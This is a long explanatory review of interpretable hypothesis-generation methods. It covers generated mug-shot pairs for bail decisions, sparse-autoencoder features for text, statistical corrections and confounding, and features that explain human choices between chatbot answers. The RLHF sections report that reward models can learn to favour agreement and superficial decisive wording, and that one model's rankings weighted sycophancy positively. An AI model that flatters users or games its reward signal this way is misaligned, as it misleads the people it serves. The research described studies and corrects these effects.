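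A common way to explain an image model is to highlight the pixels that matter most. When the researchers tried this on a network that predicts age, the method highlighted almost the whole face. Highlighting fewer pixels still would not show how a face must change to alter the prediction, so they generated pairs of faces.

1. They trained a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic mug shot.
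2. They started from a random generated face and changed its numbers in small steps, each in the direction that most changed the predicted chance of jail. Changing the pixels directly would soon have produced something that was not a face.
3. They paired the first face with the last. In one pair, the predicted chance of jail is 13 per cent for one face and 41 per cent for the other.
4. They showed 50 such pairs to each participant, who guessed which face had the higher prediction and then saw the answer. At the end, participants described the difference in their own words.

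The generated faces differ mainly in what affects the prediction, whereas two real defendants differ in many ways, most of them irrelevant to it. Ludwig and Mullainathan had outsiders name the differences because researchers might read their own ideas into the pictures.

The researchers first tried the procedure on age. Participants picked the older face 97.8 per cent of the time, and 81.5 per cent of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour. With the jailing predictions, 54 participants began close to chance and reached 67 per cent accuracy after 30 pairs. Nearly 40 per cent of them mentioned how well-groomed the defendant looked.

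To find another feature, the researchers retrained the network on jailed and released defendants matched for grooming and skin tone, and generated new pairs. About 22 per cent of the comments now described a wide or full face, a feature the researchers called "heavy-faced".

### What the two features add

Other participants then rated real mug shots for both features. Judges jailed the best-groomed quarter of defendants at a rate 5.5 percentage points lower than the worst-groomed quarter. The rate was 7 percentage points lower for the most heavy-faced quarter than for the least heavy-faced.

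These are large differences between groups, but the features are weak predictors for any one defendant. Together they reach an AUC of 0.553, which is less than half as far above chance as the network's. Adding them to the familiar features raises the explained share of the network's predictions from 22 to 27 per cent, so most of what the network uses remains unidentified. The evidence is weaker for grooming than for heavy-facedness. When Ludwig and Mullainathan controlled for each feature and all the familiar ones, the link between grooming and actual decisions fell by half and was borderline statistically significant, while the link for heavy-facedness hardly changed.

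To find out whether practitioners already knew about these features, the researchers questioned 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society. When asked what judges go by, the staff mentioned no aspect of appearance except race. After looking at mug shots, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face. The staff still guessed the judges' decisions about as well as the network did. Their guesses and the network's predictions together explained slightly more variation than the sum of what each explained alone, so the two were evidently based on different information.

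Ludwig and Mullainathan also left 19,009 cases untouched until the journal had accepted the article, and the main results were similar in those cases. The procedure works only for concepts that people can put into words. Its naming step would exclude AlphaZero's chess vectors, which grandmasters studied without a description.

### From faces to text

In *Discovery and Hypothesis Generation with Unstructured Data*, Dell and Rambachan (2026) describe four steps that many such studies share. Researchers score each item, contrast items with high and low scores, name the difference, and test the named difference on new data. The contrast is harder to set up for text. Dell and Rambachan know of no clear example in which anyone has altered a text step by step to raise a trained model's prediction, as Ludwig and Mullainathan did with faces. A researcher could ask a language model to make a headline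 more "surprising", but would already have to suspect that surprise mattered.

Researchers can compare real texts instead. Dell and Rambachan describe a study of child-protection case notes in Michigan, where investigators decide whether to open a case against a family. The researchers grouped cases that had similar risk according to administrative data. Within each group, a language model compared the notes that most strongly predicted an opened case with those that predicted it least. The model's five themes, which included signs of injury and evidence of adequate care, captured about 84 per cent of the predictive signal in the notes. But two sets of real notes can differ in many ways at once, and a language model can read only a limited number of notes.

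HypotheSAEs, the method Movva and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses an SAE to separate the text into features before using the outcome.

1. A commercial model computes an embedding of each text.
2. A TopK SAE, trained on these embeddings, re-expresses each text through a few active features out of roughly a thousand, which is enough for a collection on a single subject.
3. A Lasso regression, which has an L1 penalty on its weights, predicts the outcome from the features. The program adjusts the penalty until exactly the desired number of features, say 20, have nonzero weights.
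4. For each selected feature, GPT-4o reads ten texts that activate it strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and describes a concept that separates them. It does this three times, and the program keeps the description with the highest fidelity.
5. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, reads texts that played no part in the earlier steps and marks whether each one has the described concept. A regression then tests whether these marks predict the outcome.

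The last step tests the description rather than the SAE feature. If "mentions being surprised or shocked" describes a predictive feature poorly, the marks will predict the outcome poorly.

### How much a description can lose

Movva and colleagues proved a limit on that loss. They measure how well a feature predicts by its separation, the difference in the average outcome between texts where it is active and texts where it is not. For a description, separation compares texts with and without the concept. If the outcome lies between 0 and 1, then:

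separation of description ≥ separation of feature − δ

δ = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) ÷ (the lower of the shares of texts without the concept and with the feature inactive)

Suppose a feature has a separation of 0.30 and is inactive in 95 per cent of texts, and its description has precision and recall of 0.9. Because precision and recall are equal, the concept is as common as the feature, so it is also absent from 95 per cent of texts. Then δ is 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105, and the description must have a separation of at least about 0.195.

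Counting texts shows where the loss comes from. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 headlines, 500 activate the feature, and 60 per cent of those succeed, compared with 30 per cent of the other 9,500. The description also fits 500 headlines, 450 of which activate the feature. In the worst case, the 50 it misses all succeed and the 50 it wrongly includes all fail.

| | Successes | Headlines | Success rate |
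|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 300 | 500 | 0.600 |
| Feature inactive | 2,850 | 9,500 | 0.300 |
| Concept present | 250 | 500 | 0.500 |
| Concept absent | 2,900 | 9,500 | 0.305 |

The separation falls from 0.300 to 0.195, exactly the limit. Mistakes are rarely so unlucky, so descriptions will usually lose less.

The bound gives a reason to look for predictive features and then describe them accurately, but it guarantees little in practice. With the same precision and recall, a feature with a separation of 0.10 would have a lower limit below zero, which is no guarantee at all. Most of the significant headline descriptions had separations between 0.08 and 0.16. The bound also uses precision and recall over the whole collection, while the fidelity scores come from equal numbers of strongly and weakly activating texts. Researchers therefore still need the test on new texts.

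Dell and Rambachan measured the loss using a survey about inflation. They ran HypotheSAEs on 2,951 written answers about why prices were rising, and used 589 of them to test how well different inputs predicted each person's inflation forecast.

| Inputs | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Ten background variables | 10.8% |
| Background and 20 SAE features | 16.7% |
| Background and descriptions of those features | 14.7% |
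| Background and 479 features coded by hand | 18.4% |

Putting the features into words reduced their contribution by about a third, although these differences are uncertain with only 589 answers. The 20 descriptions still provided half the improvement of 479 hand-coded features. Some matched the hand-coded categories, such as energy and supply chains, while others, such as blaming President Biden by nickname and complaining about government "giveaways", had no match.

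Another way to limit the loss is to discard features that lack a good description. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this to detect AI-written text. They had a language model use each description to predict how strongly texts would activate the feature, and kept only features for which the predicted and true rankings of the texts had a correlation of at least 0.7. On texts like those used in training, a classifier built on the remaining features had an F1 score of 91, compared with 98 for an ordinary neural detector. On a test set from different sources, the classifier scored 92 and the neural detector scored 75. The filter had almost no effect on the classifier's accuracy in either test. Because the classifier uses how strongly the SAE features activate, the result does not show how well the descriptions alone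 would predict whether a text is AI-written.

### Tests with known and unknown answers

Movva and colleagues first tested HypotheSAEs on tasks where they knew the answer. They marked a Wikipedia article as positive if it belonged to any of a collection's five most common detailed topics, such as episodes of *The Simpsons*, and checked whether the method could recover the topics from the marks. It found two exactly. Its descriptions of the other three were too narrow or too broad. For example, it described one topic as New York State highways instead of roads across the north-eastern United States.

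They compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. BERTopic groups similar texts into topics, which a language model then names. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and uses a language model to describe the network's units. HypoGeniC gives labelled examples to a language model and prompts it directly for hypotheses. On the five Wikipedia topics, the average F1 score between the descriptions and the true topics was 0.58 for HypotheSAEs, 0.48 for BERTopic and 0.15 for each of the others. On a similar test with bills from the US Congress, HypotheSAEs scored 0.67 and BERTopic 0.65. Both tests suit methods that look for topics, so NLParam and HypoGeniC may do better on other tasks.

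The real tasks were to predict which of two Upworthy headlines for the same article got more clicks, a member of Congress's party from the text of a speech, and a reviewer's star rating of a restaurant from the text of their Yelp review. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per task. Movva and colleagues put all 20 in the same regression and counted how many were significant on new texts, so repeating an idea did not raise the count. The time and cost are for the speech task.

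| Method | Headlines | Speeches | Reviews | Total of 60 | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | 18 min | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 8 | 11 | 24 | 905 min | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 10 | 12 | 23 | 3 min | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 5 | 12 | 20 | 575 min | $11.02 |

NLParam and HypoGeniC are expensive because a language model must check their hypotheses against every training text. The researchers gave them 20,000 speeches instead of 114,000 to limit the cost. HypotheSAEs computes all its features for a text in one cheap step and uses language models only for the few features it selects. HypotheSAEs would cost $0.15 without the step that compares three descriptions.

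HypotheSAEs also predicted the outcomes best overall, but on restaurant reviews HypoGeniC explained slightly more of the variation (78 per cent, compared with 76 per cent). HypoGeniC's best hypotheses for these reviews, such as disappointment with the meal as a whole, nearly restate the rating, while HypotheSAEs found more specific complaints, including food poisoning and dishonest business practices.

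Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock won 16 percentage points more often than others, while those that asked the reader a question won 12 points less often. Mentions of photographs or images had the largest separation, 0.26, but an AUC of only 0.51. A concept can predict the outcome well in the headlines that contain it and still add little overall if few headlines do.

Earlier researchers had studied these collections closely. Economists had compiled 300 phrases from the speeches that were typical of one party or the other. Counts of these phrases predicted the party with an AUC of 0.61, and adding 33 significant hypotheses from a larger run of HypotheSAEs raised it to 0.74. For example, the phrase "oil companies" marks a Democrat but doesn't show whether the speaker is for or against them. The new description, "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices", includes the speaker's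 position. Such results show that the descriptions add information to the old lists, but not that a political scientist would find them surprising. Movva, Peng and others have since applied the same pipeline to people's choices between chatbot answers.

### Testing many features at once

If none of a thousand features were related to the outcome, about 50 would still pass the usual 5 per cent test by luck. Movva and colleagues deal with this by searching in one set of texts and testing in another. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. With 20 hypotheses, each must pass at 0.25 per cent, which keeps the chance of any false finding in a task to at most 5 per cent.

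Such corrections can remove nearly every hypothesis. Dell and Rambachan cite an earlier method that proposed 3,296 hypotheses, of which 13 survived. They also warn that the measured effects of the survivors tend to be too large. If 20 hypotheses all have a true separation of 0.10, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.03, the highest of the 20 measurements will be about 0.16 on average. A new sample or a statistical correction for the selection can fix this. Language models add another risk because they may have been trained on the test data.

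Setting data aside leaves less for the search, which is a serious problem when a survey has only a few hundred answers. Carlson (2025) therefore tests every feature at once in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*. Carlson uses an SAE that others have trained on a language model's activations, so the researcher's own dataset can be small. The SAE turns each text into about 10,000 yes-or-no features. In an experiment where half the participants receive some information and everyone then answers an open question, the method compares how often each feature appears in the two groups. Only features that pass the test get a description, and a language model then checks each description on answers set aside for this check.

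A Bonferroni correction for 10,000 tests would require a p-value below 0.000005. Carlson instead limits the chance of making k or more false discoveries, where k is a number the researcher chooses. If k is 10, the limit is 5 per cent and 200 features pass, the researcher can be 95 per cent confident that at most nine of the 200 are false. A variant limits the share of discoveries that are false. Carlson proved that, under mild conditions, these guarantees hold in large samples even when there are far more features than texts.

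Carlson also argues that automatic testing leaves researchers less room to pick the results they like, whereas in studies such as Ludwig and Mullainathan's, researchers must choose which hypotheses to test. But the guarantee covers only the features, so a feature may truly differ between the groups and still have a misleading description.

### Confounding and reversals

A finding can hold up on new data and still mislead because of a confounder, something related to both the feature and the outcome. For example, mentions of national parks help predict a politician's party, but mainly because some states have much more public land than others (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026, *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*).

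Suppose Republicans give 80 per cent of 1,000 speeches from the West and 20 per cent of 1,000 from the East. Speakers of both parties mention parks in 40 per cent of western speeches and 5 per cent of eastern ones. Republicans then give 330 of the 450 speeches that mention parks (73 per cent) and 670 of the other 1,550 (43 per cent). The separation is 0.30, even though mentioning parks does not predict party within either region. New speeches from the same regions would show the same pattern, so a held-out test would not reveal that the separation comes from region.

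Xu and colleagues change the selection step of HypotheSAEs to account for such background variables. One version subtracts each region's average from both the feature and the outcome, so that only differences within a region count. It also gives rare groups more weight, because a large group can otherwise hide a pattern in a small one.

They tested this on two collections of bills that differed in known ways, such as one having bills on mental health and the other having bills on the drug industry. When one collection had few of the relevant bills, ordinary Lasso had an F1 score of 0.23, the same as a random baseline. The new version scored 0.53, and the practical ceiling was 0.68.

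However, it fails when an effect reverses between groups. Suppose a concept appears in 60 per cent of one collection's bills and 40 per cent of the other's before 2011, and the reverse afterwards. If each collection has equal numbers of bills from the two periods, the concept appears in half of each collection and the overall difference disappears. Another version lets each feature's weight differ between groups. It was the only method that found the reversed differences, but it did no better than the random baseline when the relevant group was rare. Researchers therefore need some idea of which problem they face to choose between the versions.

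Experts on Congress and on mathematics teaching rated the hypotheses found with background variables as more useful than those found only by ordinary Lasso. Neither version can correct for unrecorded confounders.

### Why prediction does not show cause

The headline data come from an experiment in which Upworthy showed each visitor one of the competing headlines at random, so a difference in clicks is an effect of the headline as a whole. But Upworthy did not randomize individual concepts such as surprise. A headline that mentions shock may also be longer or mention a video, and the regression can adjust only for the concepts on its list. Adding "shocking" to a dull headline may therefore not increase clicks.

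The mug shot findings are more open to doubt. Judges also read the police report and hear from lawyers and sometimes the family, and the data include none of this. A badly groomed defendant may also have a drug problem or no home, and a judge might respond to that. Ludwig and Mullainathan had people rate the photographs for signs of poor mental health and low social status, and used drug arrests as a sign of drug problems. When they controlled for these measures, both features still predicted decisions, but such ratings are only a rough measure of a defendant's circumstances.

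If judges were using appearance to assess the risk of rearrest, the network's predictions should have been nearly twice as strongly related to rearrest as they were among released defendants. The researchers conclude only tentatively that judges are making a mistake, because nobody can observe what the jailed defendants would have done if released.

Ludwig and Mullainathan then ran an experiment in which online participants played the judge. The researchers randomly altered generated faces to look more or less groomed or heavy-faced, and paired them with random criminal records. Participants were more likely to jail the less groomed and less heavy-faced defendants. This supports a causal effect on the participants. However, altering one feature may also have changed other aspects of the face, and a real judge may not react the same way. Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest field experiments, such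 as improving some defendants' grooming before their hearings.

The same question arises with the Michigan case notes. The investigators who made the best decisions recorded evidence of adequate care 10 percentage points more often than the others. They may decide well because they look for such evidence, or they may be more careful in general. Dell and Rambachan propose training weaker investigators to look for evidence against their first impression and testing whether their decisions improve.

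Carlson's method can show causation more directly when participants produce the text after random assignment. If participants who received the information mention politics more often than those who did not, the information caused the difference. This does not show that mentioning politics affects what they do later.

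## What people reward when they compare chatbot answers

Chatbot developers collect data much like the data from Upworthy's headline tests. A person types a request, sees two answers and picks the better one. Developers then use many thousands of these choices to train language models, usually without knowing why people made them.

In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model. This is a network that reads a request and an answer and returns a single number, the reward R. They then train the chatbot to write answers that earn high rewards. The reward model learns from the comparisons through a formula that turns two rewards into a probability:

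P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

If two answers have equal rewards, answer A has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. If its reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73 per cent, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88 per cent. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

A reward model can predict people's choices well without showing why they made them. If it scores one answer 2 points higher than another, the difference might come from accuracy, length or flattery. If people tend to pick the answer that agrees with them, the reward model will learn to favour agreement, and a chatbot trained with it will learn to agree.

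### Scoring answers on a fixed list

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, split the single reward into smaller judgements. They wrote a list of 13 features, including helpfulness, factuality, readability and repetitiveness, and added the length of the answer. They had a language model score each answer on the 13 features, rescaled the scores to a common range, and fitted a logistic regression to learn how much weight each feature needs to predict people's choices.

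In one example, a user asks what they can create with Java programming. Answer A explains that Java is a language for making applications that run on a computer. Answer B is the single word "Robots". The table shows the three features with the largest weights when GPT-3.5 did the scoring.

| Feature | Score of A | Score of B | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.209 | 0.509 | 0.700 | 0.246 | 0.17 |
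| Enough detail | 0.913 | −0.075 | 0.988 | 0.235 | 0.23 |
| Factuality | 1.690 | −0.569 | 2.259 | 0.187 | 0.42 |

The contributions add up to 0.83, which would give A a 70 per cent chance of being preferred if the two answers were equal on everything else. About half of A's lead comes from factuality, and an ordinary reward model would not show this.

The list did not make the model worse at choosing answers. Go and colleagues had each model pick the best of 16 answers to a request, then asked Claude 2 to compare the pick with a random answer from the same 16. On HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations with an AI assistant, the compositional model's pick won 74 per cent of the time when the small model Flan-T5 did the scoring and 81 per cent when GPT-3.5 did. An ordinary reward model built from Flan-T5 won 59 per cent. Because a language model judged all the comparisons, the results are only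 indirect evidence of what people would prefer.

The explanation can only be as good as the list of features. "Helpfulness" has the largest weight, but people had been asked which answer was more helpful, so we learn little from that weight about what they were looking for. The list also has no feature for jokes or for refusing a request, so we can't tell from the model whether people like either. Go and colleagues ended by suggesting that language models might discover the features in addition to scoring them.

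### Having a language model write the list

In constitutional AI, a language model judges answers by a written set of principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts from the judgements and looks for the principles. It treats this as a compression problem, where the goal is to find at most n principles that let a language model reproduce as many of the original choices as possible.

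1. A language model reads one comparison at a time and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. The program groups similar principles by their embeddings.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
4. For each remaining principle, a language model goes through the comparisons and marks which answer the principle favours, or that it does not apply.
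5. The program ranks principles by the number of choices they get right minus the number they get wrong, and keeps the top n. It drops any that apply to less than 10 per cent of the comparisons.

The researchers first tested the method on 30 invented comparisons that followed three arbitrary rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon to raspberry ice cream. It often recovered principles close to these rules. They then took 648 comparisons by human annotators and reversed every choice. A language model given principles derived from half of these comparisons reproduced 61 per cent of the choices in the other half, while a model that simply picked the better answer matched 34 per cent.

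The principles did not help on the original choices, because the language model already shared most of the annotators' preferences. High agreement on ordinary data is therefore weak evidence that the principles are the right ones. Findeis and colleagues also acknowledge that compressing choices into principles loses information and has no unique answer, so two different lists may reproduce the same choices equally well.

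*Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon et al., 2025) selects features without using people's choices between answers. GPT-4o compares each text with five others and proposes features that set it apart. The method then removes near-duplicates and rare features. To select from the rest, it tells a smaller language model which features are true of each text and measures how well that model predicts the text's words. It adds one feature at a time, always the one that improves the prediction most.

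For their test on preference data, the researchers took 1,000 preferred answers from HH-RLHF and 1,000 from SHP, a collection of Reddit replies, and extracted 50 features from each set. GPT-4 rated answers from 1 to 10 on every feature, and a preference model learned the weights. They compared this model with one that used the 14 features from Go and colleagues, measuring win rate, which is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's pick from several answers to another of those answers.

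| Features | HH-RLHF: choices predicted | HH-RLHF: win rate | SHP: choices predicted | SHP: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 written by experts | 68.9% | 81% | 65.9% | 56.2% |
| 5 automatic | 63.6% | 83% | 61.9% | 65.1% |
| 14 automatic | 65.5% | 82% | 65.8% | 68.5% |
| 50 automatic | 68.1% | 80% | 67.9% | 55% |

With 14 features each, the automatic list matched the experts' list on SHP but was 3.4 percentage points less accurate at predicting choices on HH-RLHF. With 50 features, the automatic list nearly closed that gap and did better than the experts' list on SHP. Bravansky and colleagues can add features with almost no human work, so needing more of them is a small drawback for prediction, but a person trying to understand the preferences has a longer list to read. The method may need more features partly because it selects those that help to reconstruct a text. Topic helps a great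 deal with reconstruction but may have nothing to do with why somebody preferred an answer.

### Features of the difference between two answers

People choose between two answers, so only differences between the answers can explain the choice. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) looks for features of those differences. Its method adapts HypotheSAEs to pairs of texts, but without the bound on how much predictive power a feature can lose when it is described in words.

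1. An embedding model turns each answer into 1,536 numbers, and the program subtracts the numbers for answer B from those for answer A.
2. An SAE learns to rebuild these differences from a dictionary of 32 directions, with an average of four active for each pair.
3. For each feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs with large values and describes what distinguishes the answers. It does this five times with different examples.
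4. A cheaper model reads 300 other pairs in which the feature is active. It marks +1 if the description fits A better, −1 if it fits B better and 0 if it fits neither. The fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's values. The program keeps the best of the five descriptions, and drops the feature if the correlation is not statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction.
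5. A logistic regression estimates how each remaining feature is related to people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are fitted numbers. Including ℓ matters because people often prefer longer answers, and without it any feature that tends to appear in longer answers would seem popular.

The SAE has no ReLU, so its features can be negative. A feature for emojis is positive if answer A uses more of them, negative if answer B does, and zero if there is no difference. With a ReLU, the SAE tended to learn the same concept twice, once for each answer.

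A dictionary of 32 directions is much smaller than the thousand or so in HypotheSAEs. Movva and colleagues found that larger dictionaries predicted choices no better and had more redundant features, but also captured additional concepts. On one collection, 128 directions produced 72 distinct features, compared with 24 from 32 directions.

On average, about 20 of the 32 features had a description that passed the fidelity test. When Movva and colleagues replaced the SAE with principal components, the directions along which the differences vary most, only about five passed. The test is lenient, however, because with 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of roughly 0.18 is enough to pass. The average over all the SAE features was 0.33. They recommend using a description as a starting point and then reading pairs with a range of feature values.

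### What a collection can measure and what people chose

The first four steps don't use anyone's choices. They identify what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the features that vary between the two answers. If both answers to every question express a secular view, the data cannot show whether people prefer secular or traditional values, however many people take part.

Participants in two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. In PRISM, the answers came from 21 language models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with questions about abortion or religion. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers with instructions to express diverse values. Those answers differ in content, such as whether they stress social justice or recommend luxury. A developer could check how answers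 differ before paying people to compare them.

The regression then gives the expressed preferences, which are the features that predict what people chose. Movva and colleagues analysed seven collections after removing questions with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics problems. The table shows some of the results, with the change in win rate given in percentage points and length held constant.

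| Collection | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose, not lists | −48 | 16% |
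| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

Some preferences conflict between datasets. Visitors to LMArena, a website for comparing chatbots, voted heavily against refusals. In most of the pairs with the highest values for this feature, one model declined a toxic request and the other fulfilled it. In HH-RLHF, people preferred the refusal. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Developers often train on a mixture of such datasets, and the standard procedure cannot represent the disagreement.

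Annotators tended to reject answers that promoted sustainability, probably because those answers strayed from the question. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer urged them to rent or buy second-hand. Another wanted help building a first website and received advice about renewable energy for web hosting. Without such examples, the result could be misread as a dislike of environmentalism, although three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to penalise sustainability even where it is relevant.

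### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues compared the SAE features with a reward model they trained on the same choices, and with a regression on the full embedding differences. The figures are AUCs, so 0.5 is chance performance.

| Collection | Reward model | Embedding differences | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 |
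| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 |
| Average | 0.766 | 0.703 | 0.672 |

On average, the SAE features achieved 67 per cent of the reward model's improvement over chance. They achieved 93 per cent on LMArena but only 30 per cent on HH-RLHF, so what drove most of the predictable choices in that dataset is still unidentified.

About two-thirds of the average gap is present in the embedding differences before the SAE compresses them. These embeddings cover the answers but not the request, and they probably contain little information about whether an answer is correct. Adding terms that combine the request with the answer raised the embeddings' AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674, but most of the gap remained. The AUCs in the table come from the features' numerical values. The features' descriptions may predict less, as they did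 in Dell and Rambachan's inflation survey.

Some annotators in Community Alignment wrote down why they chose an answer. The method never used these notes, so they provide a separate check. For 5,000 comparisons, a language model judged whether the annotator's reason matched any of the four active features. It found a match in 60.4 per cent of cases, compared with 33.3 per cent for four random inactive features. The difference is good evidence that the features are related to what people noticed. But the test did not account for direction, so an annotator who liked a discussion of AI would match "does not discuss AI". People are also sometimes wrong about why they chose an answer.

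Movva and colleagues also compared the ten strongest features from their SAE with the ten strongest principles from Inverse Constitutional AI on each of five collections. Of the 50 SAE features, 43 significantly predicted people's choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. When both lists were in the same regression, 34 features and 21 principles were significant, so each list contained information that the other lacked. The principles tended to be general, such as answering the question directly and with specifics, and on LMArena none covered the formatting or the votes against refusals. One reason may be that Inverse Constitutional AI proposes its principles from single comparisons, where a general explanation nearly always fits.

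### Correcting the choices

A feature also has a value for every pair, so a developer can find the comparisons responsible for an unwanted preference. Movva and colleagues took the 1,000 LMArena pairs with the highest values for refusing unsafe requests and reversed the labels, so that the refusal counted as the winner. They trained one reward model on the original data and another on the altered data. On a benchmark's safety questions, where a random choice is right 25 per cent of the time, the first model was right 8.9 per cent of the time and the second 46.2 per cent. Scores for other abilities, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

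The new score is still below half, so the correction removed a harmful training signal but did not make the reward model reliably safe. The original labels accurately recorded that visitors preferred the unsafe answers, but the researchers decided that a chatbot should not learn from those choices. Changing the labels also moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 Elo points in the chatbot rankings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

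Other preferences are matters of taste. Most annotators in Community Alignment preferred lists to prose, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 per cent preferred prose. Giving each annotator their own weight for this one feature, based on up to 16 of their conversations, improved predictions of their other choices by up to 1.1 per cent. A developer could personalise formatting this way without personalising political features.

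### Testing whether a feature causes the choice

Movva and colleagues say they cannot tell whether any of these features caused people's choices. As with the Upworthy headlines, other qualities of the answers could be responsible, and each regression here adjusts only for length. In one further check, LMArena visitors still preferred sexual content after the researchers accounted for refusals, so the dislike of refusals does not fully explain that preference. To show causation, researchers would need to change only one feature of an answer and ask new people to compare the versions.

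*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) runs this kind of test on reward models, which can score thousands of rewritten answers with little compute. A language model called the explainer reads two answers and proposes behaviours that might explain why one earned a higher reward. A second language model adds a proposed behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower-scoring answer's reward rises and the higher-scoring answer's reward falls. The researchers then train the explainer to prefer explanations that passed.

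Even after this training, only 48 per cent of the best explainer's explanations passed in both directions, compared with 36 per cent for GPT-4o on the same reward model and 21 per cent for a method with a fixed list of attributes. This suggests that either plausible explanations of a reward are often wrong or the rewriting changes more than the intended behaviour.

For one reward model, He and colleagues found that more decisive wording, such as "you should expect" in place of "you can expect", could raise the reward. They trained the model on new comparisons in which the worse answer had such superficial features. Its score on a test of resistance to these tricks rose from 70.2 to 78.7 per cent, but the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so most of the gain did not depend on the explanations. These experiments show what changes a reward model's score, but not whether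 decisive wording also sways people, because the model may have learned to reward it from a coincidence in its training data.

### Editing the preferences in words

When a reward is a weighted sum of named features, a developer can change the weights directly. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) again uses a fixed list, this time of 329 items that a language model drew from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. The researchers used the 89 items most relevant to their experiments. A language model scored answers on each item and ranked the answers according to the constitution, and a regression on these rankings gave the starting weights. The researchers then changed a weight by hand, selected the answers with the highest new reward, and trained a model on them.

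The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the rankings by Gemma 3, one of the three models tested, produced a positive weight for it. The researchers could see and reverse this because sycophancy was on the list. To measure the effect, they asked models to rate the same text after a user said they liked it and after a user said they disliked it. A larger penalty on sycophancy substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings, including for types of text not used in training. Raising the weight on helpfulness made answers to risky requests more helpful but also more harmful.

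Gaebler and colleagues also altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that fit gender stereotypes. Models trained with ordinary reward models picked up this bias, but those trained with list-based reward models picked up very little of it, because no item on the list recorded which gender an answer favoured. Such an omission can do harm when the missing behaviour matters, because nobody can adjust its weight and training may push a model towards it unnoticed.

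*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes a method that lets people edit what a model learns about their preferences. A language model gives reasons for choosing each of two options, condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, and scores the options on them. The researchers then find the direction in an embedding that best fits each dimension. They tested this on 450 people choosing between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, with 20 choices each. Ten named dimensions predicted choices better than ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

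Some participants also saw what the model had inferred from each choice, such as a liking for emotional depth, and could keep or remove it. This raised accuracy by a further 4.5 points for dilemmas but made no significant difference for films. The film viewers still preferred the edited summaries of their tastes and rated the resulting predictions as more accurate. People's approval of a description is therefore poor evidence that it predicts their choices.

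Wojtowicz and colleagues also applied the method to chatbot answers, without testing it on people. The 15 dimensions, which included conciseness, structure and clarity, captured only 6 per cent of the variation in the embeddings, compared with about 15 per cent for dilemmas and films.

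## Features inside protein and DNA models

People can check a description of how two chatbot answers differ by reading the answers, but they can't check a description of a protein by reading it as text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds, and biologists write it as a string with one letter for each amino acid. The chain folds, so amino acids far apart in the string can end up side by side and form, for example, a pocket that holds a zinc atom, which a biologist can't see by reading the string.

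Protein language models learn from proteins written as strings of letters, one for each amino acid. *Trainable subnetworks reveal insights into structure knowledge organization in protein language models* explains that training typically hides some amino acids at random and has the model predict them from the rest. For example, every third amino acid in collagen is glycine, written G, so a model given a stretch of collagen with G at positions 1, 4 and 7 should give G a high probability at position 10. Most regularities in proteins are much harder to spot. The model's output, a probability for each of the 20 letters at each hidden position, is as hard to interpret by eye as the input.

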